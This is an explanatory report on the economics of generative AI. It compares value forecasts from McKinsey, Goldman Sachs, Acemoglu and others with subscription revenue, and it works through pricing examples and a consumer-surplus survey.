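# Why AI subscription revenue may fall short of the value forecast for generative AI

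## Value, willingness to pay and revenue

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code and other material in response to requests written in plain language. Most people use it through a chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude. Their makers usually offer a free plan and a monthly subscription that allows heavier use and includes stronger models. They also sell to businesses, which buy access for their staff or build the models into their own software.

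According to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, OpenAI first charged a fee to keep the site usable while computing power was short, not to raise revenue (Michigan Public, 2026). Expectations for subscriptions are now much higher. Forecasters put the yearly economic value of generative AI in the trillions of dollars, but Bowley and Wadford (2026) report in *Not quite mAInstream* that only about 3 percent of Bank of America's customer households pay for an AI service. Whether that contrast is alarming depends on what each number measures, and people who argue about it often treat value and revenue as the same thing.

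### Value, price and what lies between

The value of a product is the benefit it brings its users, expressed in money. For someone who drafts a difficult letter with a chatbot, it is what the saved hour and the better letter are worth to them. Economy-wide forecasts instead estimate added output, productivity or profits, regardless of who receives them. They largely leave out what people gain from using AI at home, and they include the gains of firms that use AI but don't sell it.

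Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a product, and it depends on the alternatives. Someone who can use a decent free chatbot will pay at most what a subscription's improvement over it is worth to them.

People have reasons to misstate how much they would pay, so researchers try to design studies in which honest answers serve participants best. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised chatbots, participants bid for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. The researchers then picked one model at random and compared the bid with what the service cost them to provide. Participants who bid at least that much got access at cost, and the rest got nothing and paid nothing. Since the bid doesn't affect the price, participants gain nothing by bidding more or less than the subscription is worth to them. A person who values it at $5 but bids $3 misses a bargain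 if the cost is $4, and if they bid $7, they may have to pay $6.

Willingness to accept is the least money for which a person would give up a product they already have. It is often higher than the same person's willingness to pay for that product, because income limits what people can offer while nothing comparable limits what they can demand, and because most people dislike losing a thing more than they enjoy gaining it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) asks chatbot users for their willingness to accept because they already have access. This is reasonable for measuring welfare, but the answers are a poor guide to what a seller could charge. The paper also acknowledges that answers to a hypothetical offer may differ from what people would do with real money at stake.

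Consumer surplus is the value users get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Someone who would pay $50 for a plan and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that willingness to accept also measures this surplus, because a person who gives up a product also stops paying for it, so the compensation they demand is already net of the price.

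Revenue is the money that customers pay. It differs from profit because the seller still has to pay for computing power, research and staff.

### Ten users and a $20 plan

Suppose a chatbot has ten users and its paid plan costs $20 a month. Each user upgrades only if the paid plan is worth at least $20 a month more to them than the free one. The amounts below are invented and in dollars a month.

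| User | Value of paid plan | Value of free plan | Extra value from upgrading | Payment | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 120 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 100 |
| Ben | 70 | 45 | 25 | 20 | 50 |
| Carla | 50 | 35 | 15 | 0 | 35 |
| Dev | 40 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Ela | 30 | 25 | 5 | 0 | 25 |
| Finn | 18 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 16 |
| Gita | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Hugo | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Iris | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
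| Jon | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **355** | **235** | **120** | **40** | **280** |

Ana and Ben subscribe, and the other eight stay on the free plan. The ten users receive $320 of value in total, $190 from the paid plan and $130 from the free one. The seller collects $40 in revenue, one-eighth of that value, and the remaining $280 is consumer surplus.

Carla values the paid plan at $50 but does not buy it at $20, because the free plan already gives her $35 of that value. Upgrading would cost her $20 and add only $15 of value.

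Suppose an economist asks all ten how much money they would need to go without any chatbot for a month. Truthful answers would match the surplus column. The mean is $28 and the median is $20.50, both above the subscription price, and five of the ten would turn down $20. Only two of the ten are potential subscribers, however, because the economist asked about losing chatbots altogether and the seller is charging for the step from the free plan to the paid one.

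The extra value from upgrading also caps what the seller can earn. Even a seller who could charge each user exactly that value would collect only $120. Users would keep the other $235 as long as the free plan exists. A seller with a single price would earn less. At $59 a month only Ana would subscribe, but she would bring in more than the $40 that Ana and Ben would pay together at $20 each. Sellers therefore have a reason to offer an expensive plan for heavy users alongside the ordinary one.

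Abolishing the free plan would raise revenue from $40 to $100, because Carla, Dev and Ela would also subscribe, but only if no rival offers a free chatbot of similar quality. The seller would also lose Finn, Gita, Hugo, Iris and Jon, who might have seen advertisements or come to need the paid plan later.

### From users to revenue

Subscription income over any period is the product of four numbers:

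**subscription revenue = users × conversion rate × monthly price × months kept**

The conversion rate is the share of users on a paid plan, and months kept is the average number of months subscribers pay within the period. If Ana subscribes for a full year and Ben cancels after six months, the average is nine, and the year's revenue is 10 × 20% × $20 × 9 = $360.

"How many households pay for AI and how much they spend" gives evidence on the first two factors, and "Why most users stay on free plans, and what advertising can earn from them" explains why the conversion rate is low. "How competition and cancellations limit subscription income" covers price and how many months subscribers stay. Revenue from business subscriptions is calculated the same way, with employees in place of users, and is covered in "What businesses use and what they pay for".

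The most easily overlooked factor in subscription revenue is how long subscribers keep paying. If 5 percent of subscribers cancel each month, a new subscriber makes an average of 9.2 payments in the first year, so a $20 plan brings in about $184 instead of the $240 from a full year. At 10 percent, the average is 7.2 payments, or about $144. The retention rate, the share still paying after a year, would be 54 percent in the first case and 28 percent in the second.

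Changing one factor can also change the others. If the seller raised the price from $20 to $24, both Ana and Ben would stay and monthly revenue would rise to $48. At $30, Ben would leave and revenue would fall to $30. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price changes by one percent. A more generous free plan may attract users but lower the conversion rate. Ten more people like Jon would double the number of users without adding any subscription revenue.

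### Why a free chatbot barely appears in GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of an economy's size, is a poor tool for comparing value with revenue, because statisticians build it mainly from what buyers pay. When somebody uses a free chatbot, "no market transaction occurs", as the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson write in a newspaper essay excerpted by The Dangerous Economist (2025). The official figures include subscription fees, but Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, point out that the standard framework has no explicit place for free use in household consumption. In the ten-user market, households spend $40 a month on the chatbot, and the eight people on the free plan add nothing to that total.

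Under the draft rules in the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, a chapter for the 2025 edition of the international accounting standard, statisticians value a commercial company's output at its price, which for a free product is zero. They defend this by treating the free version as a means of selling the paid one, whose price includes a mark-up to cover both. On this view, Ana and Ben pay for everybody, and the measure of the seller's total output is complete even though the free plan is not recorded separately.

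The argument holds only if the seller's sales cover its costs, which isn't the case when a chatbot seller funds its free users with investors' money. If the seller rents the computing power from a cloud company, the cloud company's contribution to GDP rises and the seller's falls by the same amount, so the free service adds nothing to GDP overall.

Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, propose counting free use in the national accounts as barter, in which people receive a service and give their attention or personal data in return. They value the service at what it costs to produce. Only household use would add to GDP directly. When a salesperson translates a customer's question with a free chatbot, the chatbot is an input to the firm's work, like electricity, so counting it would not change GDP.

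Other economists want to count the benefit itself. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) sets out a wider measure that includes what people gain from new and free goods, estimated through choice experiments. Coyle and Poquiz also list the option of using the price of the paid version as a stand-in for the value of the free one.

These methods give very different answers for the same eight people. If serving each free user costs the seller $1 a month, valuing the service at cost adds $8. Using the users' own valuations adds $130, and using the $20 subscription price adds $160. The last figure is $30 too high in this example because the five people who value the free plan at less than $20 fall short of that price by more, in total, than Carla, Dev and Ela exceed it.

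The mismatch between welfare and GDP existed before chatbots. Brynjolfsson (2025) gives Facebook and Wikipedia as examples of free goods. A household that stops buying encyclopedias because Wikipedia is free is better off, but GDP is lower by the price of the books. Similarly, someone who replaces a paid translation service with a free chatbot benefits, while measured consumption falls.

Who produces this unrecorded value is also disputed. According to *A Note on the Value of Free Services* (2019), households produce the part beyond advertising and data revenue by combining digital tools with their own time, much as a family makes a meal from groceries. National accountants leave such home production out of GDP. If that description is right, some of the $280 was never potential revenue for the seller.

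Quality improvements raise a separate difficulty, which also affects paid plans. Statisticians can adjust prices when a product improves, so that the same fee for a better model counts as more output. But a better model is not necessarily more valuable to the buyer. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026), a commentary on work by Anton Korinek and Patrick McKelvey, objects that extra speed and power may matter a great deal to users up to some point and much less after it. A model twice as capable might raise the value of Carla's upgrade from $15 to $16, and she would still be on the free plan.

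### Two readings of the gap

One interpretation is that most people do not pay for generative AI because it does not matter much to them. In *GenAI's adoption puzzle*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans asks why so many people who know chatbots, and know how to use them, find them useful only about once a week if the technology is as transforming as its makers believe. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (Evans, 2026), quoted by Willison (2026), he argues that if people cannot think of anything to do with a chatbot on an average day, "it hasn't changed their life". OpenAI calls the problem a "capability gap", meaning that people use only part of what the models can do. Evans suspects that OpenAI uses the phrase to avoid admitting that the product has yet to find its market. Kantrowitz (2026) raises the possibility that consumer AI is levelling off, with the technology yet to find its proper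 form outside business.

On the other reading, revenue is low because users get far more value than they pay for. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes Collis and Brynjolfsson, who argue that the value is missing from GDP "because most of the benefit accrues to users rather than the companies". Many who hold this view also predict that people will start paying as they come to depend on the tools. Turley told Michigan Public's audience that there is room to quadruple the number of ChatGPT users who pay.

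The prediction that a large surplus will turn into revenue needs separate evidence, because users can keep most of the value indefinitely, particularly if free plans improve as fast as paid ones. Turley himself expects that subscribers will always be a minority.

The weak-demand reading is unreliable where it relies on payment alone, because people may decline to pay for something they value, as Carla did when she refused a plan worth $50 to her. Evans's argument is harder to dismiss because it is based on how often people use chatbots, not on what they pay. The best reply is that something used rarely can still be valuable, as a doctor is to a patient who visits once a year. That is true of some uses, but it does not easily justify a monthly subscription.

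Revenue alone cannot show which explanation is right, because both can produce the same revenue. Suppose that Ana and Ben are as before, but each of the other eight users gets only $1 of value a month from the free plan and would get $2 from the paid one. The seller still collects $40. If the seller had no free rival and withdrew the free plan, all eight would leave and revenue would stay at $40, whereas in the original market three more people would subscribe and revenue would rise to $100. No real company can run this test cleanly, because users who lose one free chatbot can switch to another.

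## How the trillion-dollar forecasts are calculated

Most trillion-dollar figures in headlines about generative AI are value forecasts. Consultants and economists calculate them by estimating how much work AI could speed up or take over, mainly inside businesses. They don't count subscribers. A few of the figures are revenue forecasts, which estimate payments, but much of that money goes to companies that make servers or rent out computing power.

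### Adding up business uses

In June 2023 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, estimated in *The economic potential of generative AI* that the technology could be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. Its researchers listed 63 business uses, such as answering customers' questions and writing software, estimated what each could be worth to the firms adopting it, and added up the results. About three-quarters of the total came from customer service, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development.

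Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on customer service, and a chatbot lets it handle the same calls for $7 million. The researchers would count the $3 million saved as value. If the company pays $300,000 a year for the chatbot, the seller's revenue is a tenth of that value. If competition from a cheaper rival pushes the fee down to $100,000, the seller's revenue falls by two-thirds, but the value forecast doesn't change.

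McKinsey's newer estimate uses a different method and covers the United States instead of the world. *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI and other automation could generate $2.9 trillion a year there by 2030. For each occupation, the report multiplies the number of workers, their pay and the share of their hours that employers would automate by 2030 in a middle scenario. If a firm pays someone $80,000 and software takes over a quarter of their hours, the total includes $20,000, whether the firm gives that person other work, cuts their hours or leaves them idle. The report describes the money as resources that automation could release for other uses, and it does not analyze the effect on GDP.

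The $2.9 trillion is therefore a total of wages, with nothing subtracted for what firms would pay for the software and robots. It also includes kinds of automation other than generative AI. American wages come to a little over $10 trillion a year, so reaching $2.9 trillion would require employers to automate more than a quarter of paid work, measured by pay, within about five years. Yee and colleagues note that electricity took more than thirty years to spread and that adoption of today's technology may take decades.

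McKinsey's strategy consultants are more cautious about what firms are achieving now. According to The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional*, they find most current tools speed up existing work without changing how firms organise it, and they expect the larger gains only after firms redesign the work.

### Goldman Sachs: 7 percent of world output

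Economists usually start with the tasks people do in their jobs. In March 2023 Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs used a database that describes the tasks in more than 900 American occupations. They judged that AI could do 13 of its 39 types of work activity, including gathering information and routine administration, up to a difficulty of 4 on a scale of 7. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is rated 4, and analysing the cost of medical care at every American hospital is rated 6. On these assumptions, AI could automate about a quarter of work in the United States and 18 percent worldwide.

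The economists then assumed that AI would displace workers if it could do at least half of their job. These workers make up about 7 percent of American employment, and the economists assumed that most of them would find new, slightly less productive jobs. Another 63 percent would keep their jobs and become more productive. The economists based the size of that improvement on studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, which mostly found 2 to 3 extra percentage points of productivity growth a year. Early adopters may be unusually well-run, so those studies could overstate what AI would do for other firms.

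Together, these assumptions imply that annual growth in American labour productivity, or output per hour worked, would be about 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years. Extending the calculation to other countries gives a 7 percent rise in annual world output, or almost $7 trillion.

The ten years begin when about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, rather than on a fixed date. Electric motors and personal computers reached that point about twenty years after they were invented. The average boost across the countries in the analysis is 1.4 percentage points a year, which would compound to about 15 percent over a decade. Hatzius and colleagues do not show how this becomes 7 percent of world output, except to say that they expect poorer countries to gain later.

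The forecast's own alternative scenarios put the yearly boost at anywhere from 0.3 to about 3 percentage points. The low end assumes AI can do only tasks of difficulty 2, such as skimming a short article for its main point, and the high end assumes it can do tasks of difficulty 6. Spreading the gains over thirty years instead of ten cuts the yearly boost to a third.

At the time, the bank considered all this too uncertain to include in its regular economic forecasts. When it added AI to them in October 2023, the effect was much smaller. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Lifts US, Global Long-Term Growth Forecasts on AI Boost* (2023) gives it as 0.1 percentage points of extra American growth in 2027, rising to 0.4 points in 2034. Goldman Sachs' *What Is the US Economy's Potential Growth Rate?* (2025) puts potential growth at about 2.1 percent a year until 2029, with AI adding more in the early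 2030s, and Goldman Sachs' *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026) describes "a multi-decade structural shift". The $7 trillion that some people quote as Goldman's forecast is what the bank thought possible after widespread adoption, which is much more than it expects in the next ten years.

### Acemoglu's calculation, step by step

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, started from a similar share of work but reached a gain about a tenth the size in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He uses a version of Hulten's theorem to estimate the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from its labour and capital combined. Under the theorem, a modest efficiency gain in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity by the size of the gain multiplied by that part's share of the economy. For example, if firms that make up 5 percent of the economy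 cut their costs by 10 percent, total factor productivity rises by 0.5 percent.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, has four inputs:

1. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning that it could do most of the work in them, account for about 20 percent of GDP.
2. Automating is profitable for only 23 percent of those tasks. AI therefore affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent, of GDP.
3. On the tasks it affects, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs. This is the average of two early results, a 40 percent gain in writing tasks and a 14 percent gain in customer service.
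4. Labour makes up about 57 percent of the cost of those tasks, so the saving on total cost is 0.27 × 0.57, or 15.4 percent.

**0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.0071, or 0.71 percent**

Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.71 percent is the total over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. The economist Tyler Cowen stressed this in his 2024 Marginal Revolution post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* because he would have found 0.71 percentage points a year plausible. In a $30 trillion economy, about the size of the American one, 0.71 percent is roughly $210 billion a year. The published version of Acemoglu's paper lowers the estimate to 0.66 percent.

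Acemoglu also thinks the number may be too high. The early experiments tested tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Much other work depends on context and has no obvious right answer for a model to learn from. Allowing for this lowers the gain to less than 0.55 percent in the first version of the paper.

### Same formula, twice the exposure

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, combines Acemoglu's formula with an adoption timetable based on earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing. It projects that generative AI will make the economy 1.5 percent larger by 2035, nearly 3 percent larger by 2055 and 3.7 percent larger by 2075. In a $30 trillion economy, those gains would be worth about $450 billion, $900 billion and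 $1.1 trillion a year.

Arnon estimates that 40 percent of the economy is exposed to AI, twice Acemoglu's figure, although both used the same ratings. Eloundou and colleagues, who made the ratings, sorted tasks into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. They gave a score of 0.5 to the group of tasks of which AI could do between 50 and 90 percent. Acemoglu took the score to mean that AI could do half the work and left the group out. Arnon used the group's definition instead and counted those tasks at 70 percent. For tasks that AI could do almost entirely, Arnon used a weight of 95 percent, while Acemoglu used 75 percent.

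Arnon's reading fits the definitions better, and using the original scores directly as weights gives nearly the same exposure, 38 percent. Still, interpreting one column of scores differently can double a forecast for the entire economy.

The other inputs change over time in Arnon's version. Labour savings start at 25 percent, the average of several studies, and rise to 40 percent over the coming decades. The share of GDP that AI affects grows from just under 10 percent to about 15 percent in twenty years. The boost to yearly growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s and then fades as firms run out of profitable uses. The economy ends up permanently larger but growing hardly any faster than before.

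### How the answer reaches trillions

The formula can produce a much larger number even if no single assumption is extreme. The table applies it to world output of about $100 trillion, the total implied by Goldman's figures of 7 percent and $7 trillion. This overstates the result, because poorer countries have fewer office jobs. Each row changes one of Acemoglu's inputs, and the last column also includes the changes from the rows above.

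| Input changed | Acemoglu's value | New value | Yearly gain from this change alone | Yearly gain with earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $0.7 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
| Share of the economy exposed | 20% | 40% | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| Labour cost saving | 27% | 40% | $1.0 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Share profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | $1.5 trillion | $4.6 trillion |
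| Share profitable to automate, raised further | 23% | 77% | $2.4 trillion | $7.0 trillion |

Both 40 percent values come from Arnon, while the 50 and 77 percent values are illustrations. The estimate passes the top of McKinsey's 2023 range if the exposed share doubles, the saving rises by half and the share worth automating roughly doubles. To reach Goldman's total, firms would have to automate about three-quarters of the exposed work. Labour's share of costs has less influence. Even if AI saved as much on every other cost as on labour, that change alone would raise the base figure only to $1.2 trillion.

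The inputs to the formula describe the cost of doing work, and most of the saving goes to employers, their workers and their customers. The formula does not include a monthly fee, a number of subscribers, a conversion rate or any use at home.

Comparisons between forecasts often go wrong because one is in dollars and another in percent. The Next Web compares a $4.4 trillion estimate from McKinsey with a 0.5 percent productivity gain from Acemoglu and calls the gap "a hundredfold difference". On $100 trillion of world output, 0.5 percent is $500 billion, so the gap is about ninefold. Part of that gap comes from comparing McKinsey's estimate of potential value with Acemoglu's ten-year projection.

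Other estimates fall in between. Apollo Academy's *Academic studies inconclusive about the impact of AI on productivity* (2026), a table from an investment firm, lists academic results that range from Acemoglu's 0.7 percent to a cumulative 6 to 12 percent, over periods of ten to twenty years. The estimate from the US Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget forecasts for Congress, is near the low end. According to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, the office assumes 0.1 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 1 percent after a decade.

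### The case for higher forecasts

The low estimates rely on old evidence. The experiments behind their savings tested tools such as the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, an early programming assistant, and models have improved faster than the forecasts of 2023 and 2024 assumed. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says AI now writes 80 percent of the company's code, The Next Web reports. Yee and colleagues estimate that software agents could already perform tasks that take up 44 percent of American working hours, compared with a quarter of work in Goldman's 2023 baseline. Part of the difference arises because the McKinsey figure includes software other than generative AI and abilities that developers have shown only in a laboratory. Even so, Arnon's projection, which takes decades to reach a 40 percent labour saving, looks slow when AI agents at a utility company in the McKinsey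 report have already cut its average cost per call by about half. A consulting firm chose that example, so it is better evidence of what AI can do than of what a typical firm will get from it.

The share of exposed tasks worth automating is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. His figure of 23 percent comes from a 2024 study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues, where a firm often had to pay for a custom system to do something like recognise spoiled ingredients in a bakery. Adapting an existing chatbot to a new use costs far less, which is a good reason to expect a higher share for language models, though nobody has estimated it as carefully. The table shows how much depends on this share.

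The formula also leaves out whole kinds of gain. Arnon lists changes in product quality, new products, new kinds of work and effects on innovation among the things the projection ignores. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's impact on the entire economy but sets aside the most important channels. The objection is fair, because faster research could keep raising output year after year, whereas cheaper paperwork raises it once. But it doesn't supply a better estimate, and the omitted channels could also include losses, such as worse products.

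Some forecasters expect much more. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) describes a scenario that Yale researchers built from a survey of economists and technologists, in which American productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year for five years, compared with 1.8 percent a year over the last decade. Output per hour would then be about 3.5 percent higher than on the old trend.

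The official statistics don't settle the matter. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis has measured 1.9 percent excess productivity growth since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, according to The Next Web, already more than double the gain Acemoglu forecasts for a full decade. However, AI may not be the cause. Goldman Sachs finds that American productivity has grown faster throughout the last five years, a period that began before chatbots were in wide use, and in March 2026 its economists still saw no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy (Fortune, 2026).

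Acemoglu's estimate of 0.7 percent looks too low, because his exposure figure rests on a doubtful reading and his profitable share on a poor match. A gain of several percent is plausible. Its timing is much harder to predict, and that also matters to a seller with bills to pay this year.

### Forecasts of sellers' revenue

Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg, forecasts sellers' revenue from generative AI. In June 2023 it predicted that the market would grow by 42 percent a year, from $40 billion in 2022 to $1.3 trillion in 2032 (Business Today, 2023). According to the financial news service Structured Retail Products, its latest forecast is $2.3 trillion by 2032, or 22 percent of all technology spending. Its 2025 estimate was $1.8 trillion. Bloomberg's analysts attribute the increase to growing use of AI agents for programming and customer service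 and to the computing power needed to run models.

This forecast is much closer to the money that AI companies hope to collect, but most of it is not chatbot revenue. According to *Generative AI Revenue Will Reach $1.3T in 2032*, 85 percent of the 2022 market, about $34 billion, was spending on infrastructure for training models. Only 5 percent, about $2 billion, was spending on software, web and professional services, the categories closest to a product that people use. The companies building the models paid for the infrastructure, often with investors' money, so their spending counted as market revenue before users had paid for anything.

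The 2032 forecasts have a broader mix, though hardware is still a large part of it. DIGIT, a technology news site, lists £105 billion for AI servers, £73 billion for storage and £71 billion for AI assistant software in the 2023 version. The assistant software, which includes specialised business tools, is about 7 percent of the $1.3 trillion total at the exchange rate of the time. In the latest version, spending on training alone is $658 billion, or 29 percent of the total.

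Adding up revenue from suppliers and their customers can also count the same money more than once. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 for a chatbot, the chatbot company spends $12 of it on cloud computing, and the cloud company spends $6 of that on servers. The three companies' sales total $38, but the subscriber paid only $20. Comparing a market forecast with OpenAI's subscription income therefore means comparing the sales of an entire supply chain with those of one company near the end of it.

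### From many users to trillions in sales

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption of generative AI at close to 53 percent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. A common argument infers from such wide use that generative AI must be worth trillions, and from that value that its sellers will earn trillions.

Whether generative AI creates trillions of dollars in value depends on how many people use it, how much of their work they do with it, and how much time or money it saves them. A user can be a programmer who works with AI all day or someone who asks for a recipe once a month. In the second half of 2024, 26.4 percent of American workers used generative AI at work, according to a survey that Arnon cites. Yet Arnon estimates that AI added only 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025. The time saved must also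 go into something useful. If an employee finishes a report an hour early and spends the hour waiting for a meeting, the employee has gained something, but the employer's output hasn't changed.

Home use needs a separate estimate. The AI Index puts U.S. consumer surplus from generative AI, the value people get beyond what they pay, at $172 billion a year by early 2026. That is well short of a trillion dollars, and sellers could turn it into revenue only by charging more.

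Even if the value is in the trillions, sellers will earn trillions only if they collect a large enough share of it. A firm has no reason to keep paying more for a tool than it saves or earns by using it, and it will usually insist on paying much less. If sellers collected a tenth of the value, as in the customer service example, McKinsey's upper figure of $4.4 trillion would bring them $440 billion a year. They would need 23 percent of it to reach $1 trillion. At Acemoglu's rate of gain, the worldwide saving would be $0.7 trillion, so sellers would fall short of $1 trillion even if they collected all of it.

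The share of the value that AI companies can collect depends on competition among them and among the firms that buy their tools. When rival AI companies offer similar tools, prices fall towards the cost of running them. When all the firms in an industry adopt the same tool, competition forces them to pass much of the saving on to their customers through lower prices.

The money may also go to other sellers or come in a form other than subscriptions. An employer can buy AI inside software it already uses, or pay a cloud company for each request. An ordinary consumer plan at $20 a month would need about 4.2 billion subscribers, more than half of the people alive, to bring in $1 trillion a year.

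## What users say chatbots are worth to them

Businesses can measure what a chatbot saves them, but households keep no record of what its answers are worth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the benefit by offering people money to go without AI. The AI Index's figure of $172 billion a year in American consumer surplus comes from their April 2026 paper.

### One question, seven possible offers

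The researchers asked each participant whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. Each person saw one offer and answered yes or no. This is easier than naming a figure, and participants can't raise the offer by pretending to want more. The questionnaire in the appendix uses "any AI tool" instead of "all AI tools", and a hurried participant could take "any AI tool" to mean a single tool.

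The first survey took place in July 2025, with 1,491 usable responses, and the second in March 2026, with 1,908. The researchers recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and used quotas to match the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. They turned away anyone who had never used generative AI but kept people who had tried it once or twice. In March 2026 these light users made up 15 percent of the sample, occasional users 41 percent and regular users 44 percent. To catch careless answers, the researchers added an invented chatbot to the list of products, and nobody claimed to use it.

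### From yes or no to a dollar figure

A participant who refuses $50 has shown only that their willingness to accept is above $50. Combining the answers shows how the share of people who accept rises with the offer. The researchers describe that relationship with a logit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no choices:

**probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))**

Here p is the offer in dollars and ln p is its natural logarithm. A statistical program chooses α and β to match the answers as closely as possible. The slope, β, measures how strongly people respond to a larger offer. Because the formula uses the logarithm, doubling the offer from $10 to $20 changes the odds of acceptance by the same factor as doubling it from $100 to $200.

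The median is the offer that half of users would accept, calculated as e^(−α/β). In March 2026 it was $11.48 (the paper's text gives $11.40).

The mean is the area under the curve that shows what share of users would refuse each offer. Take three users who value AI at $2, $10 and $30 a month. All three refuse any offer below $2, two refuse offers between $2 and $10, and one refuses offers between $10 and $30. The area is 2 × 1 + 8 × 2/3 + 20 × 1/3, or $14, which is the average of the three values. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure the area only up to $500, their highest offer, so they count any higher value as $500. Their mean for March 2026 is $124.50 a month.

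### Calculating the $172 billion

To get a national total, the researchers multiplied the mean by the number of users and by twelve months:

**$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = $172 billion**

The number of users comes from a separate survey by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, who found that 56 percent of American adults used generative AI in late 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied that share to the 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64, so the total leaves out older users.

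*AI's overlooked $97 billion contribution to the economy*, an earlier essay by Collis and Brynjolfsson in the *Wall Street Journal*, used the same method to estimate a surplus of $97 billion for 2024. Sex, Drugs and Economics' *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) quotes the calculation, which was $98 a month for 82 million users. The latest update from Brynjolfsson and colleagues, based on a July 2026 survey, puts the surplus at $183 billion.

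| Survey | Mean value per month | Median | Users | Yearly surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | $98 | about $3 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | $3.39 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | $11.48 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | slightly below $124.50 | – | over 122 million | $183 billion |

The user count for July 2026 is a minimum, calculated from a total value of $183 billion and an average below $124.50 per user. Between March and July 2026, the average fell slightly, and the total grew only because more people used AI. The average was the same in late 2024 and July 2025, so the increase in total value from $97 billion to $116 billion came entirely from more users. The average rose only between July 2025 and March 2026, by 27 percent.

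Even the growth in that period is smaller than it looks. The July 2025 estimate uses an adoption rate of 48 percent, which Bick and co-authors measured in February. By August 2025 the same series had reached 55 percent. Using the August rate gives 113 million users and a surplus of about $133 billion, so the surplus would have grown by about 30 percent by March 2026 instead of 48 percent. The paper acknowledges that the dates of the two sources do not match precisely. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) gives growth of 54 percent, from a starting figure of $112 billion that does not appear in the paper.

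### The shape of the curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues publish the mean and the median but not the slope of the curve. It can be recovered, because only one slope produces both a median of $11.48 and a mean of $124.50 with values capped at $500. That slope is about 0.41, and the formula becomes:

**share of users who would refuse p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p / 11.48)^0.41)**

The slope and the table below are new calculations from the published figures, not results from the paper.

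| Monthly value of AI | Share of users above it | Number of users above it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 73% | 84 million |
| $10 | 51% | 59 million |
| $20 | 44% | 51 million |
| $50 | 35% | 41 million |
| $100 | 29% | 34 million |
| $200 | 24% | 27 million |
| $500 | 18% | 20 million |

One of the paper's regression results supports the slope of the recovered curve. Multiplying the offer by about 2.7 (raising ln p by one) increases the probability of acceptance by 8.7 percentage points on average in the regression, compared with 8.5 points on the curve.

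### Why the mean is eleven times the median

The slope is low, so people's valuations are very spread out. On the recovered curve, a quarter of users value AI at less than 80 cents a month and another quarter at more than $165. How high the top valuations go strongly affects the mean but not the median.

The half of users below the median contribute about $1.10 of the $124.50 average, less than 1 percent. The 18 percent above $500, counted at $500 each, contribute almost $90, or about 70 percent. Most of the estimated $172 billion is therefore the value of AI to roughly one user in six.

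Of the people offered $500, 12 percent refused it, compared with 18 percent on the curve. Those who refused would still add $60 to the mean on their own, nearly half of the published figure. Lowering the curve to 12 percent at $500, with a straight line from its value at $200, would reduce the mean by about $7.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the $500 cap makes their total an underestimate, because some of the people who refused $500 would have wanted much more. That is right, but the cap also determines much of the result. With a cap of $200, the same curve gives a mean of about $64 and a total of $89 billion. With a cap of $1,000, the mean is about $200 and the total about $280 billion. With no cap, the mean is infinite, because a curve with a slope below 1 falls too slowly for the area under it to be finite. The median avoids this problem and is the better guide to what a typical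 user would say.

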